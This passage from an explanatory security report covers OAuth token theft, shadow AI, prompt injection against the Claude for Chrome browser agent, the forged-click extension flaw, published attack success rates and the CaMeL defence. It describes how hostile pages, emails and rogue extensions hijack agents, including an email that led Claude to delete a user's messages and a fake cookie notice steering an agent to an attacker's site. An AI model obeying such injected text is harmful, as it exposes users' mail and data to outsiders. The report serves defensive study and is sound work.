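| Expiry and revocation | Could have helped if the token stopped working before the attacker used it | Ended the theft from Salesforce |
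| Safe storage of secrets | Appears to have protected variables marked sensitive | Would have left fewer passwords to find in Salesforce |

By default, Google Workspace users can give any third-party app access to their account data, according to *Restrict App Access in Google Workspace*, a help page by Harshawat for the company New Harbor. An administrator can instead allow only apps that request basic sign-in information, or block every app that the organisation has not configured. Google's guide describes a list of apps that users have requested, which lets the security team decide whether to approve an app before it receives an access token.

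If approval takes three weeks, some employees will copy company files into a personal account and use the tool there, where the administrator cannot see it. A team that blocks new grants therefore needs to answer requests quickly and offer an approved product for common tasks.

People often call the use of AI tools without formal review "shadow AI". One breach doesn't show how common it is, but a security team can get a minimum figure for its own organisation by comparing the apps that have accessed its Google data with those it has approved. The figure will miss employees who paste text into a chatbot through a personal account, because this doesn't give an app access to the organisation's Google data. It can also miss recently authorised apps, since Google says that details usually appear 24 to 48 hours after authorisation.

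The inventory should record each grant separately, because one product can have several. Context.ai also had a Chrome extension with its own OAuth grant that let it read a user's Google Drive files. Blasco found that Google had removed the extension from its store on 27 March. Vercel's bulletin gave administrators the identifier of one Context.ai app to look for, and searching for only that identifier would have missed the extension's grant.

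The companies that process data for a product also change. In 2026, Salesloft announced that it was adding two more AI companies, Ada and 1Mind, to those that process data for its services. A review from the year before would not have covered them. It makes sense to repeat the review when a supplier adds such a company or requests a new scope, and to remove grants that nobody uses.

A security team should compare the permissions a product requests with the task it is meant to do. Google lets administrators restrict an app to specific Google data, so they can approve it without granting "Allow All". A tool that makes presentations might need a folder of source material, but it has no obvious need for the whole mailbox. The comparison is harder for general-purpose agents, because users buy them for tasks they have not yet thought of. The team can start such an agent with read access to a few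 sources and add permissions as users need them.

If a token expires quickly, a thief has little time to use it. In August 2026 Vercel began general sales of a service built on this idea. An application requests a token when it needs one, and the token is limited to that task. Zandi, Sabic and Voytenko (2026) argue in *The end of credential sprawl for agents* that a vault makes a long-lived token harder to steal but no less dangerous once stolen.

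Their criticism of vaults is fair, although they are promoting their own product. Short token lifetimes help less against an intruder who controls the application or has stolen a refresh token and the credentials needed to use it, because that intruder may be able to request fresh tokens just as the application does. Forrester also recommends sender-constrained tokens, which work only for a client that can prove it holds a particular key, so a thief who had copied only the token could not use it.

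It helps to know before a theft who can cancel the stolen tokens. Salesloft invalidated all the affected OAuth tokens at once by replacing the keys that identified Drift to other services. It could not do this for customers who had connected Drift with their own API keys, so it told them to revoke those keys themselves. A security team should therefore record in its inventory how to cut off each product, and practise doing so without waiting for the supplier.

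To decide when to revoke a token, the team needs a sign that someone has stolen it. Salesloft published the internet addresses Drift normally connects from and advised customers to treat successful connections from anywhere else as suspicious. If a supplier uses fixed addresses, a team can set up this check before any theft. The team also needs logs that go back far enough to show the theft. Trend Micro says that many Google Workspace subscriptions keep OAuth logs for six months by default, which was enough for the Context.ai theft but might not be for a slower one.

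Vercel announced on 20 April that new environment variables would be sensitive by default, meaning their values could not be read back once saved. According to the release notes for its command-line tool, this applied to variables for live sites and previews unless the user opted out, while those for development stayed readable. With the new default, a developer who forgot the setting would be unable to look up a harmless value later, rather than leaving a password exposed.

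Vercel has since changed the system again. According to its *Config and Secret environment variables*, updated in August 2026, users should label each variable as Config, which stays readable, or Secret, which nobody can view after saving. Vercel also deprecated a policy that let teams force every new variable for live sites and previews to be sensitive, according to *Environment variables now use Config and Secret types*. The new labels are clearer, and the old policy hid many values that were not secret. But a security team that relied on the policy now has to trust each developer to classify passwords correctly, or check the labels itself.

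A program can read the Secrets it needs even when people cannot, so an attacker who can change a customer's code may still be able to make the program reveal one. Besides keeping each key out of any model's prompt, the customer can limit the damage by giving the key few permissions and replacing it regularly.

Replacing keys after a breach is a large job. Trend Micro estimates that a Vercel project commonly has 10 to 30 environment variables, so a company with 50 projects could have 500 to 1,500 credentials to replace. The true number would usually be lower, since many variables hold ordinary settings, but someone would have to check them all. Vercel warned customers that deleting a project or even their account was not enough, because a stolen key keeps working at the service that issued it until someone revokes it there.

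## Claude for Chrome: what a user can control and what risk remains

An agent that works in a web browser does not need an OAuth grant for each account, because the user has already signed in. Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's Chrome extension, uses those logins to read pages, click, type and fill in forms. Anthropic began testing it by invitation in August 2025. By July 2026 it was in beta for all paid subscribers, and in August 2026 Anthropic announced its general availability under the name Claude in Chrome. The Vercel breach suggests that security teams should review their OAuth grants, but those grants do not show which accounts the extension can reach.

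### The whole trifecta in one window

Suppose a user who is signed in to their email asks the extension to compare hotels, and one of the guest reviews contains instructions for an AI agent. The agent reads this untrusted content while it has access to the user's private data, and it can send that data out by opening a web address or submitting a form. Anthropic says browsing increases the risk of prompt injection because any page, embedded document or advertisement can carry instructions, and because the agent can take many kinds of action that an attacker could exploit.

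Preventing a browser agent from sending data out is harder than it was with the mail assistant, whose developer could leave out the sending tool. A browser agent can send mail with general actions such as clicking and typing, and the click that sends an email is technically the same as the click that opens the next page of results. Opening any page also sends a request to a server, so an agent that couldn't send anything out couldn't browse. The developer can limit the agent to certain sites or judge each action in context, but both are weaker protections than removing a tool.

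Private data can also get into the prompt without the agent looking for it. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, Claude takes screenshots of the tabs it is working in, and anything visible in them becomes part of the conversation.

When Anthropic announced the pilot, Willison (2025) repeated in *Piloting Claude for Chrome* his prediction from two days earlier that the whole concept of an agentic browser extension was "fatally flawed". He gave Anthropic credit for devoting most of its announcement to the risks.

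### A forged click

In late April 2026, the security company LayerX reported that Claude for Chrome trusted any script running on claude.ai, Anthropic's website, without checking whose script it was. Another browser extension could therefore give Claude any prompt, even if the user had granted that extension no permissions. The attack did not require a hostile web page. LayerX called the flaw ClaudeBleed, and it drew more attention than any other that year. In May, Anthropic restricted such outside requests to nine built-in tasks. Three were practice exercises for new users, three worked with the websites DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow, and three read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar.

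In July, The Hacker News (2026) reported a finding by Manifold Security, another security company, that other extensions could still start those nine tasks. Claude for Chrome started a task when the user clicked a particular button on claude.ai. Browsers record whether a click came from a person or a script, but Claude for Chrome did not check this. Any other extension that could run a script on claude.ai could create the button and click it.

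In the default approval mode, "Ask before acting", Claude displayed a box and read nothing until the user approved, but in "Act without asking" it carried out the task without asking for approval. Manifold scored the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 in the other. One task had Claude find promotional messages in Gmail and click their unsubscribe links, according to TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript*.

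Manifold demonstrated unauthorised access to mail and documents, but neither news report describes how the rogue extension would then have collected what Claude had read, which it would need to do to steal the data. The flaw mattered most for an extension with access to claude.ai but not to Gmail. An extension with permission to read every website would have had little need of the flaw, since it could read Gmail directly.

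Manifold classified the forged click as indirect prompt injection in OWASP's list of risks. The label fits poorly, because the attacker supplied only the click, while Anthropic had written the prompt and the model carried it out as intended. Claude for Chrome was an ordinary confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its own authority. Manifold got the same result with three different Claude models, and a model that resisted every injected instruction would still have read the mail. Unlike prompt injection, the flaw also had a complete fix. Manifold said that one line of code rejecting clicks made by scripts would be enough.

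Anthropic has since added a classifier that compares each action with the user's original request. This is a sensible defence against a hostile web page, but it would probably not stop a forged click, because the click creates a false request and reading the mail matches that request.

Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May, and Anthropic acknowledged it the next day. Anthropic then closed the report, saying that the earlier ClaudeBleed report, which "remains open pending a complete fix", already covered the problem. It marked its internal report as resolved before 9 June. But when Manifold examined version 1.0.80 on 7 July, eight versions after the one it had first tested, the relevant code was unchanged. The Hacker News unpacked that version and confirmed this. As of 14 July, Anthropic had not released a patch or responded publicly.

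Manifold had also reported that the side panel, where the user talks to Claude, could start with all permission checks off if its internal address contained that setting. Anthropic treated the report as information rather than a flaw, because only the extension could set that address, and it did so for tasks the user had told it to run unattended. This is defensible as long as no other bug lets an outsider set the address. Anthropic's decision on the forged click is harder to defend, because the attack worked and the fix was small.

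Other extensions remained a problem after July. In November, Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* described a flaw in Claude Dispatch, a feature for sending work from a phone or browser to Anthropic's desktop program. An extension that could control claude.ai could use Dispatch to run code on the user's computer, or on another computer signed in to the same Claude account. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman points out that other Claude features also let claude.ai direct an agent on the user's computer.

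### What the user can decide

The user and Anthropic each control part of every safeguard.

| Safeguard | What the user controls | What only Anthropic controls |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Which sites Claude may use, and whether it must ask each time | Which types of site Claude always refuses to open |
| Accounts | Which accounts the browser is signed in to | What Claude captures from the tabs it works in |
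| Other extensions | Which ones to install or remove | Whether Claude checks who is making a request |
| Approval | Which of three modes to use | What the automatic check blocks |
| Resistance to injection | Which of the offered models to use | How it trains the models and screens web content |

The user's best protection is to run the extension in a separate browser profile that is not signed in to sensitive accounts, as Anthropic recommends. This keeps those accounts' data out of the extension's reach, so it helps against both forged clicks and hostile pages, however the model behaves. It also makes the extension much less useful. Anthropic strongly advises against using it for medical information, legal documents, financial accounts, or work accounts with sensitive company data. Yet Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, recommends it for internal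 dashboards and supplier portals, many of which hold such company data.

Restricting which sites Claude can use helps when a task needs only a few sites and none of them carry text from strangers. A company administrator can impose a list of approved sites on everyone in the company. Such a list protects a mailbox less well, because an approved mail site can both deliver text from strangers and send data out.

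Users can also remove other extensions. After Manifold's report, Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) advised users to remove any they did not fully trust. It also suggested disabling Claude for Chrome on computers used for sensitive email until Anthropic had a fuller fix. Few users can judge which extensions run scripts on claude.ai, so the simplest policy is to keep as few installed as possible.

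The approval modes have changed since Manifold's tests. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* now lists three:

- "Manually approve", formerly "Ask before acting". Claude proposes a plan that names the sites it will use. Once the user approves the plan, Claude works within it and asks again before using another site or taking certain sensitive steps, such as downloading a file.
- "Automatically approve". Software checks each action and blocks those it considers unsafe. Claude then looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user.
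- "Skip all approvals", formerly "Act without asking". Claude does not stop to ask, and no software checks its actions.

Anthropic also lists things Claude must never do in any mode, including making purchases, permanently deleting files and completing instructions from emails or web content. The last rule is much harder to enforce than the others. Claude can usually tell when it is making a purchase, but a prompt injection succeeds because Claude does not recognise that it is following an outsider's instruction. The two help pages also give different rules for entering sensitive data into a website. According to one, Claude may do so with the user's permission, and according to the other, it may not do so at all.

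Anthropic tells users that they remain responsible for everything Claude does in the browser on their behalf. It is fair to hold users responsible for the accounts and approval mode they choose, but they could not have discovered that the extension accepted forged clicks.

### How carefully people check approval requests

In the default mode of July 2026, only the approval box could stop a forged click from reaching the user's mail. The best measurement of how well such boxes work comes from the Anthropic coding-agent study described earlier, in which 86.4 per cent of testers failed to refuse a clearly dangerous command.

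Browser users might do better or worse. A request to send an email to an unfamiliar address is easier to understand than a line of code, and a box that appears when the user has asked for nothing is suspicious in itself. But users learn very little from a request to click a button on a familiar site. They also approve a plan before Claude has read the pages, so they cannot yet know what instructions Claude will find there.

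Anthropic calculates that its automatic system would have missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands in that study. If a person also had to approve whatever the system let through, and the two made mistakes independently, the share missed would fall only to about 9.5 per cent (0.11 × 0.864). In practice the gain might be smaller, because a command that looks harmless to the software may look harmless to a person too. It might also be larger, if people who see fewer requests read each one more carefully.

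Based on these figures, "Automatically approve" seems a better default than asking about everything, and Anthropic now uses it as the default in the newer version of the side panel. Anthropic still advises users to follow the work closely, or return to manual approval, when a task involves money, important files or messages sent in their name. This advice is reasonable for a single email that the user will read anyway, but much less realistic for an hour of routine clicks.

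### Published attack success rates

Anthropic released its first figures on attack success with the pilot. BGR's *Anthropic Just Launched A Claude Agent For The Chrome Browser* reported that the company ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, with Claude acting autonomously. In one, an email about "mailbox hygiene" led Claude to delete the user's messages. Attacks succeeded 23.6 per cent of the time without safeguards and 11.2 per cent with them, which Willison considered a catastrophic failure rate. On a separate set of browser-specific attacks, safeguards reduced the rate from 35.7 per cent to zero.

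In November 2025, Anthropic published the results of a test with an adaptive attacker, one that changes its approach in response to what happens. The attacker combined techniques known to work and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Against Claude Opus 4.5, it succeeded 8.0 per cent of the time without safeguards, 7.6 per cent with the original safeguards and 1.4 per cent with improved ones. Against the three other models tested, it succeeded between 1.9 and 2.4 per cent of the time with the improved safeguards.

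By August 2026, no attack in that test succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even without the extra safeguards. Anthropic therefore replaced it with stronger attacks collected from professional red-teamers, who are hired to find a system's weaknesses by attacking it. The table gives the main results for browser use.

| Date | Model | Attacker | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
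|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Pilot version | 123 prepared test cases | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Adaptive, 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| August 2026 | Opus 4.5 | Stronger attacks from professional red-teamers | 17.6% | 16.7% (safeguards of November 2025) |
| August 2026 | Opus 5 | The same stronger attacks | 3.8% | 0% |
| August 2026 | Fable 5 | The same stronger attacks | Not given in the text | 0.3% |

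The rates for November 2025 and August 2026 count only attacks that reached the model, because Claude sometimes never opened the page or email containing the instructions. Anthropic checked the successful attacks on Fable 5 by hand and found that all of them occurred in low-severity scenarios.

The fairest evidence of progress is that, without safeguards, the success rate of the newer attacks fell from 17.6 per cent against Opus 4.5 to 3.8 per cent against Opus 5, a large improvement in the model itself. The results for Opus 4.5's safeguards are less reassuring. In November 2025 the improved safeguards appeared to remove more than four-fifths of successful attacks, but the strongest safeguards from that month removed only about one-twentieth when tested against the newer attacks. The two tests are not exactly comparable, because Anthropic changed some conditions in between, including how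 it graded results and whether the model reasoned at length before acting. Even so, anyone who relied on the 1.4 per cent figure in 2025 would have badly underestimated how often better attackers would succeed against the same system.

Other figures from Anthropic look better than those in the table but call for the same caution. Anthropic gives an attack success rate below 0.08 per cent for Opus 4.8 on an internal test that combines known techniques. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of a larger set, the share of vulnerable scenarios in that set could still be as high as 2.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, and real attackers will not draw their attacks from the same set.

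According to a comparison of model documents by the technology news site VentureBeat, OpenAI's April 2026 document for GPT-5.5 reports one prompt injection test, which uses known attacks on connectors that link the model to outside services. OpenAI gives a single score and doesn't show how attackers' success rate grows with repeated attempts, so the result cannot be compared with Anthropic's browser rates. The same comparison found no prompt injection test in Google's documents for Gemini 3. A reader who compared only the published failures could easily conclude that Anthropic has the weakest product because it reports the most. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

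### Why the tests disagree

An attack success rate depends on the model, its safeguards and the attacker. Tests disagree mostly because their attackers differ in skill and persistence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, re-tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but many had been tested only against a fixed list of known attacks. The team instead chose an attack method suited to each defence and gave it plenty of computing power. Some attacks came from software that repeatedly rewrote a prompt and kept the versions that worked best, and others came from a competition with more than 500 human participants.

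Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12 defences. Two defences that restate or mark the user's real task had let through as little as 1 per cent of a standard set of attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded against them more than 95 per cent of the time. Against a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2 to 96 per cent. Three of four detectors that screen text for attacks failed more than 90 per cent of the time, and the fourth failed 71 per cent of the time. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent, while the human participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

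The 12 defences did not include Anthropic's complete browser system, so these results do not imply that Claude for Chrome would fail 90 per cent of the time. The researchers sometimes gave the attacker feedback, such as a detector's confidence score. Someone who plants instructions on a web page and waits for victims usually learns much less from each failure. But that attacker can buy a Claude subscription and practise on their own account first, so a test with a fixed list of old attacks probably overestimates the defence.

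Developers can also train a model on a poor collection of attacks. Companies commonly run automated attack tools, keep the injections that work and train the next model to resist them. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, reports an experiment by researchers in Canada, China and Sweden, who ran two attack tools against the same small model on 560 tasks. One succeeded on 68.75 per cent of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks. The other succeeded on 33.39 per cent and produced 4,282.

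The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tried three unfamiliar attacks on both copies. The copy trained on the larger collection did worse. The most effective attack hijacked it in 19 of 40 test tasks (47.5 per cent), against 11 (27.5 per cent) for the other copy. The researchers think the more productive tool kept finding the same few tricks in new wording, so the model learned to resist those and little else. The test was small, and all its tasks were chosen because simple attacks had already broken the untrained model on them. The result would be weak evidence alone, but the same pattern appeared in three of the team's four set-ups.

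The experiment is directly relevant to Anthropic's method because Anthropic also trains Claude on a growing library of successful attacks. A large library may still cover few techniques. Anthropic draws on outside red-teamers, monitoring of real use and automated tools, which should make its library more varied. The fall in Opus 5's rate on the newer attacks suggests that the training is helping, though the result would be more convincing if outsiders with no access to the library had designed the test.

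The risk also depends on the task. In February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 reported by VentureBeat, none of 200 attack attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. A good result for a coding agent therefore doesn't reliably predict how the same model will behave in a browser. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) concludes from a study of 14 models that, to compare models properly, testers must change only one thing at a time and let the attacker adapt.

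### From one hostile page to a hundred

Even a low success rate can add up to a high risk over many hostile pages. The formula given earlier for hostile emails, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, also applies to pages if attempts are independent. With a success rate p of 1 per cent and n = 100 pages, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. At 0.3 per cent, the rate for Fable 5 with safeguards, the chance is 26 per cent. At 0.08 per cent, the chance is just under 8 per cent for 100 hostile pages and 55 per cent for 1,000.

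Attempts are often not independent. In a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, a single strong attack against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If attempts were independent, the success rate would be 38 per cent after ten attempts and 99 per cent after 100. The measured rates were 33.6 and 63 per cent. For Opus 4.6 operating a computer, independence would make a success within 200 attempts almost certain, but the measured rate was 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

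The likely reason is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose one attack in ten works 10 per cent of the time and the other nine never work, for an average of 1 per cent. If a user meets 100 different attacks chosen at random, the formula is right and the risk is 63 per cent. If the user meets the same attack 100 times, the risk is only about 10 per cent, because nine times out of ten that attack never works. But when it does work, it is likely to work on many other people who use the same model with the same safeguards.

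The formula can also underestimate the risk, because an attacker who learns from failures gets better. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) had one AI system try to extract secrets from a chatbot, sending ten attacks per round and revising them according to the replies. After 25 rounds, no defence had failed completely. In longer runs, every defence that depended on a model broke, between round 39 and round 277. The attacker usually made almost no progress for a long time and then obtained nearly everything in a single round. A rate estimated from the first 25 rounds would not have predicted these failures. The attacker was talking directly to a chatbot whose built-in safety filters were off, so these round counts do not apply to browsers.

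The only defence that held in those tests was a fixed filter that blocked any reply containing text from the chatbot's hidden instructions. The company behind the study sells tools for checking such safeguards, but the result agrees with David C's preference for rules in ordinary code. The filter can't be applied directly to a browser agent, because nobody can list all the private text the agent might come across in a user's accounts.

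The average risk per page is lower than p because most pages contain no attack. If a share q of the pages an agent reads is hostile, the risk per page is q × p. Suppose, for illustration, that one page in 100,000 is hostile and p is 1 per cent. The risk is then one in ten million per page, or about 0.1 per cent over 10,000 pages. Not every successful attack steals data, as the low-severity cases for Fable 5 show.

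Users can keep q low by sending the agent only to sites they know, and preferably to pages where strangers cannot post. They have much less control over q when the agent reads their email, because anyone who knows a journalist's or an executive's address can send 100 hostile messages in an afternoon.

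## CaMeL: a design that limits what injected text can do

A user who receives hostile email can only keep the agent away from it or hope that the model doesn't follow its instructions. A developer can also build the application so that a model reading a stranger's text cannot choose the next action. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, published in March 2025 by Debenedetti and colleagues from Google and ETH Zurich, describes one such design, called CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"). CaMeL needs no change to the model, and it is meant to limit the damage even when an injection fools a model completely.

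### Two models, an interpreter and a set of policies

CaMeL builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which proposes splitting an assistant between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never receives text from outside. A quarantined model reads the outside text and has no tools. If the quarantined model summarises an email, the privileged model receives only a name for the summary, such as "email-summary-1". It can pass that name to ordinary software, which then displays the summary.

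This split stops a stranger's text from choosing the tool, but the text can still influence what the tool acts on. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how the CaMeL team found this gap in his design. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document he requested at the last meeting, and says Bob's address and the document's name are in the notes. The privileged model makes a sensible plan, and the quarantined model looks up the address. If an attacker has tampered with the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and the assistant then sends the document there.

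CaMeL closes the gap by recording where each value came from. It handles a request in five steps:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of the Python language. It does this before anything reads outside text, so that text cannot add a line to the program.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes its tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from outside text, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model, which must answer in a set form, such as an email address.
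4. The interpreter tags every value. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which describes a later design based on CaMeL, explains that the tags record the value's sources and its permitted readers. A value computed from other values carries their history with it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the call, its inputs and their tags, and allows or denies it. A policy is a short function that somebody has written in advance.

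The privileged model must be good at planning and programming, but a smaller model can do the quarantined work, perhaps on the user's own computer. Willison points out that running the smaller model locally would also help privacy, since the company running the privileged model would never see the user's mail or files.

### Sending Bob his document

Suppose a guest at the meeting can edit the notes, and the document is a budget that the user has already shared with Bob. The first four lines of the program produce these values:

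| Line of the program | Value | Source | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the latest meeting notes | The notes | Shared notes file | Everyone at the meeting |
| Ask the quarantined model for the document's name | "Budget" | Shared notes file | Everyone at the meeting |
| Ask the quarantined model for Bob's address | An email address | Shared notes file | Everyone at the meeting |
| Fetch the document with that name | The budget | The user's files, selected by a name from the notes | The user and Bob |

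The fifth line sends the budget to the address. If the address is Bob's, the policy for the sending tool allows the call because Bob is allowed to read the budget. If the guest has replaced the address with their own, the program stays the same, but the quarantined model returns the guest's address. The policy then blocks the email or requires the user's approval, because the guest is not allowed to read the budget.

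The policy in this example checks whether the recipient is allowed to read the data. The policy in Willison's simplified account instead allows an email only if the recipient is trusted. That would also stop the guest, but it could block the legitimate email too, because Bob's real address came from the same untrusted notes. The first policy avoids this false alarm only because the user had already shared the budget with Bob. If Bob had asked for the document because he had no access to it, the system would have to ask the user under either policy.

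The user would then see a request to approve sending the budget to a particular address. This is better than most approval requests because someone who knows Bob can probably tell whether the address is his. It still works only if the user reads the request carefully.

The guest could also change the name of the document, so that the program fetches a list of salaries and sends it to Bob. The policy based on readers stops this if Bob is not allowed to see the salaries, but a policy that checks only the recipient does not. Neither policy would stop the guest from substituting another document that Bob is allowed to read, in which case Bob would get the wrong file but no data would reach an outsider.

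### How many tasks CaMeL completes

Researchers usually test such designs on a benchmark introduced in *AgentDojo* (2024), which has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security test cases. It simulates an office with email, a calendar and files, as well as a bank account, a travel-booking service and the team chat program Slack. Each security case combines an ordinary task with an attacker's goal, and the attacker's text appears where a stranger's text naturally would, such as in an email. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that fixed code, rather than a language model, then judges whether the attack worked by checking the simulated accounts, for instance to see whether money has moved.

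The CaMeL team reports different completion rates in different versions of its paper. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, a critique first posted in May 2025, quote 67 per cent, which must come from the March version. Aktagon's short summary, *CaMeL* (2026), gives 77 per cent with CaMeL and 84 per cent for an undefended system, figures that appear to come from the June 2025 revision.

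Other teams have since run CaMeL and got much lower completion rates. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, tests CaMeL's released code on the full benchmark. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), which also proposes an alternative, tests it on the 16 banking tasks, running each three times. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compares CaMeL with other defences on newly written attack cases.

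| Source of the figure | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL paper, March 2025 | 67% | Not quoted |
| CaMeL paper, apparently June 2025 | 77% | 84% undefended |
| *SecureClaw*, June 2026 | 30% | 61% with SecureClaw |
| Garby and colleagues, 2026, banking only | 37.5% | 67% and 71% with CaMeL's policies off (two models) |
| *The Devil is in the Context*, November 2026 | 27.5% | 90% with PromptArmor, which looks for injected text |

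The banking tests suggest that the policies account for much of the loss. When Garby and colleagues turned the policies on, completion fell to 37.5 per cent with both models. The size of the drop is uncertain because, with only 16 tasks, the margin of error is about 27 percentage points either way. Garby and colleagues cite a similar result for TypeGuard, another system with strict rules about data, which completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without its policies and 8 with them. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions.

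Some of the loss comes from having to write the program first. An ordinary agent can work out a tool's output format by looking at the output, but CaMeL's privileged model has to write code for output it will never see. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) therefore gave every tool in their tests a full description of its output, as the CaMeL team had done. Without these descriptions, a test would understate CaMeL's usefulness.

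CaMeL also uses more computing than an undefended agent. With GPT-4o, the median AgentDojo task needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). Tallam and Miller estimate that an assistant with a GPT-4 model could take more than ten seconds to process ten emails. This delay matters little when a report runs overnight, but much more when a user is waiting for an answer.

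### How many attacks it stops

According to Garby and colleagues, the CaMeL paper reports two successful injections. In one, the user told the agent to pay whatever a file said, and the attacker had changed the file. The CaMeL team considers this an attack the design isn't meant to prevent. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews that recommended one hotel, and the benchmark's text-matching check counted the quotation as a success for the attacker. In the SecureClaw comparison, none of the 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL.

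Separating the two models stops many attacks before any policy applies. Garby and colleagues classified the 144 combinations of banking task and attack. In 97, the attack needed an action that would never appear in a program for the user's task. For example, a program that summarises recent payments has no line for making a payment. In the other 47, the program contained an action that the attacker could use, so only the tags and policies could guarantee protection.

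With the policies off, the attacker succeeded in 3 of the 141 runs in that second group with one model, and in none with the other. Judged by those runs alone, the policies stopped very few attacks and cut the number of completed tasks by nearly half. But the runs used a fixed set of attacks, and an attacker who could guess the program might choose a false value to suit it.

The separation can also fail if the privileged model writes a careless program. One banking task told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it precisely. With the policies off, CaMeL's privileged model wrote a loop that read each instruction and ran the matching tool, so text in the file could again determine which tools ran. Two attacks succeeded this way, although they were of a kind the separation should have stopped.

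AgentDojo's original attacks no longer reveal much about the strongest models. On an expanded version of the benchmark, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that attacks on undefended agents succeeded 1.5 per cent of the time with Claude Fable 5 and never with GPT-5.5. *The Devil is in the Context* had to create new cases to find differences. On those cases, attacks succeeded 17.5 per cent of the time without a defence, 7.5 per cent with PromptArmor and 2.5 per cent with CaMeL. These three rates are multiples of 2.5 per cent, which would fit a test of 40 cases. If so, CaMeL stopped only two more attacks than PromptArmor. It also completed far fewer tasks.

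That comparison favours PromptArmor for anyone who expects attackers to use similar text. But CaMeL's program stays fixed however the attacker words the text, whereas most of the detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested failed once attackers adapted to them. CaMeL's guarantee is more valuable when an attacker has a strong reason to keep trying and a single success would do serious harm, as with a company's payments or a journalist's sources.

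### What gets past the design

The protection depends on correct tags and policies. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that 23.1 per cent of attacks that planted false data rather than instructions succeeded against CaMeL's normal mode. They succeeded because the software lost track of where a value had come from when the quarantined model extracted it. A strict mode stopped all of the attacks. Engineers can fix this programming fault, but it shows that even a sound design can fail if it is implemented incorrectly.

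Somebody also has to write a policy for every tool. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, warn that a firm with hundreds of tools could end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. They suggest sorting actions into three levels of risk: reading open data would need only a basic check, changing the user's own files might need a quick confirmation, and sending email or money would need the full check and stronger approval. This should reduce the number of questions users have to answer, but the company would still have to assign each tool to a level and keep the list up to date. The CaMeL paper, as quoted by Willison, lists policy upkeep and user fatigue among the design's limitations.

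Outside text can still mislead an application that uses CaMeL. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves in a formal model that, when the plan is fixed, an injection cannot add a tool call but can make an answer wrong. For example, if a user asks for a summary of their inbox, a stranger's email can cause the quarantined model to leave out a warning from the bank. Tallam and Miller describe a document containing a false instruction to forward it to an outside address. A summary might repeat the instruction, and an employee might follow it.

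If the program chooses between actions based on what the quarantined model finds, false content can also determine which action runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering. In one demonstration, the program told the agent to close any cookie notice on a web page. The attacker had made an advertisement look like such a notice, so the agent followed the program by clicking the advertisement, which took it to the attacker's site.

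Data can leak through the program's visible behaviour as well as through a message. Tallam and Miller give the example of a program that makes one web request for each unit of a secret number, so anyone who can see the server's log can learn the number by counting the requests. Timing and error messages can also reveal information.

Lines that do not run can also leak information, and Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's tracking can miss this. Suppose a value starts as "yes" and changes to "no" only if the user's bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the change never runs, and CaMeL's interpreter doesn't mark the value as depending on the balance. A later line could then send an email whenever the value is "yes", revealing that the balance is high. They also found that CaMeL writes a new program after a failure without fully tracking what the failure revealed. Each attempt can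 disclose one yes-or-no fact about a secret, so repeated attempts could disclose all of it.

An outsider cannot write the program, so these leaks require a program that happens to contain a suitable choice or loop. That makes them harder to exploit than a mail assistant that obeys any email. They would be a greater concern if the attacker could influence the user's request, which CaMeL trusts. In SearchLeak and CoSnitch, a link supplied the prompt as if the user had typed it. CaMeL's privileged model would have received the attacker's words as the request, and only the policies could have stopped the theft.

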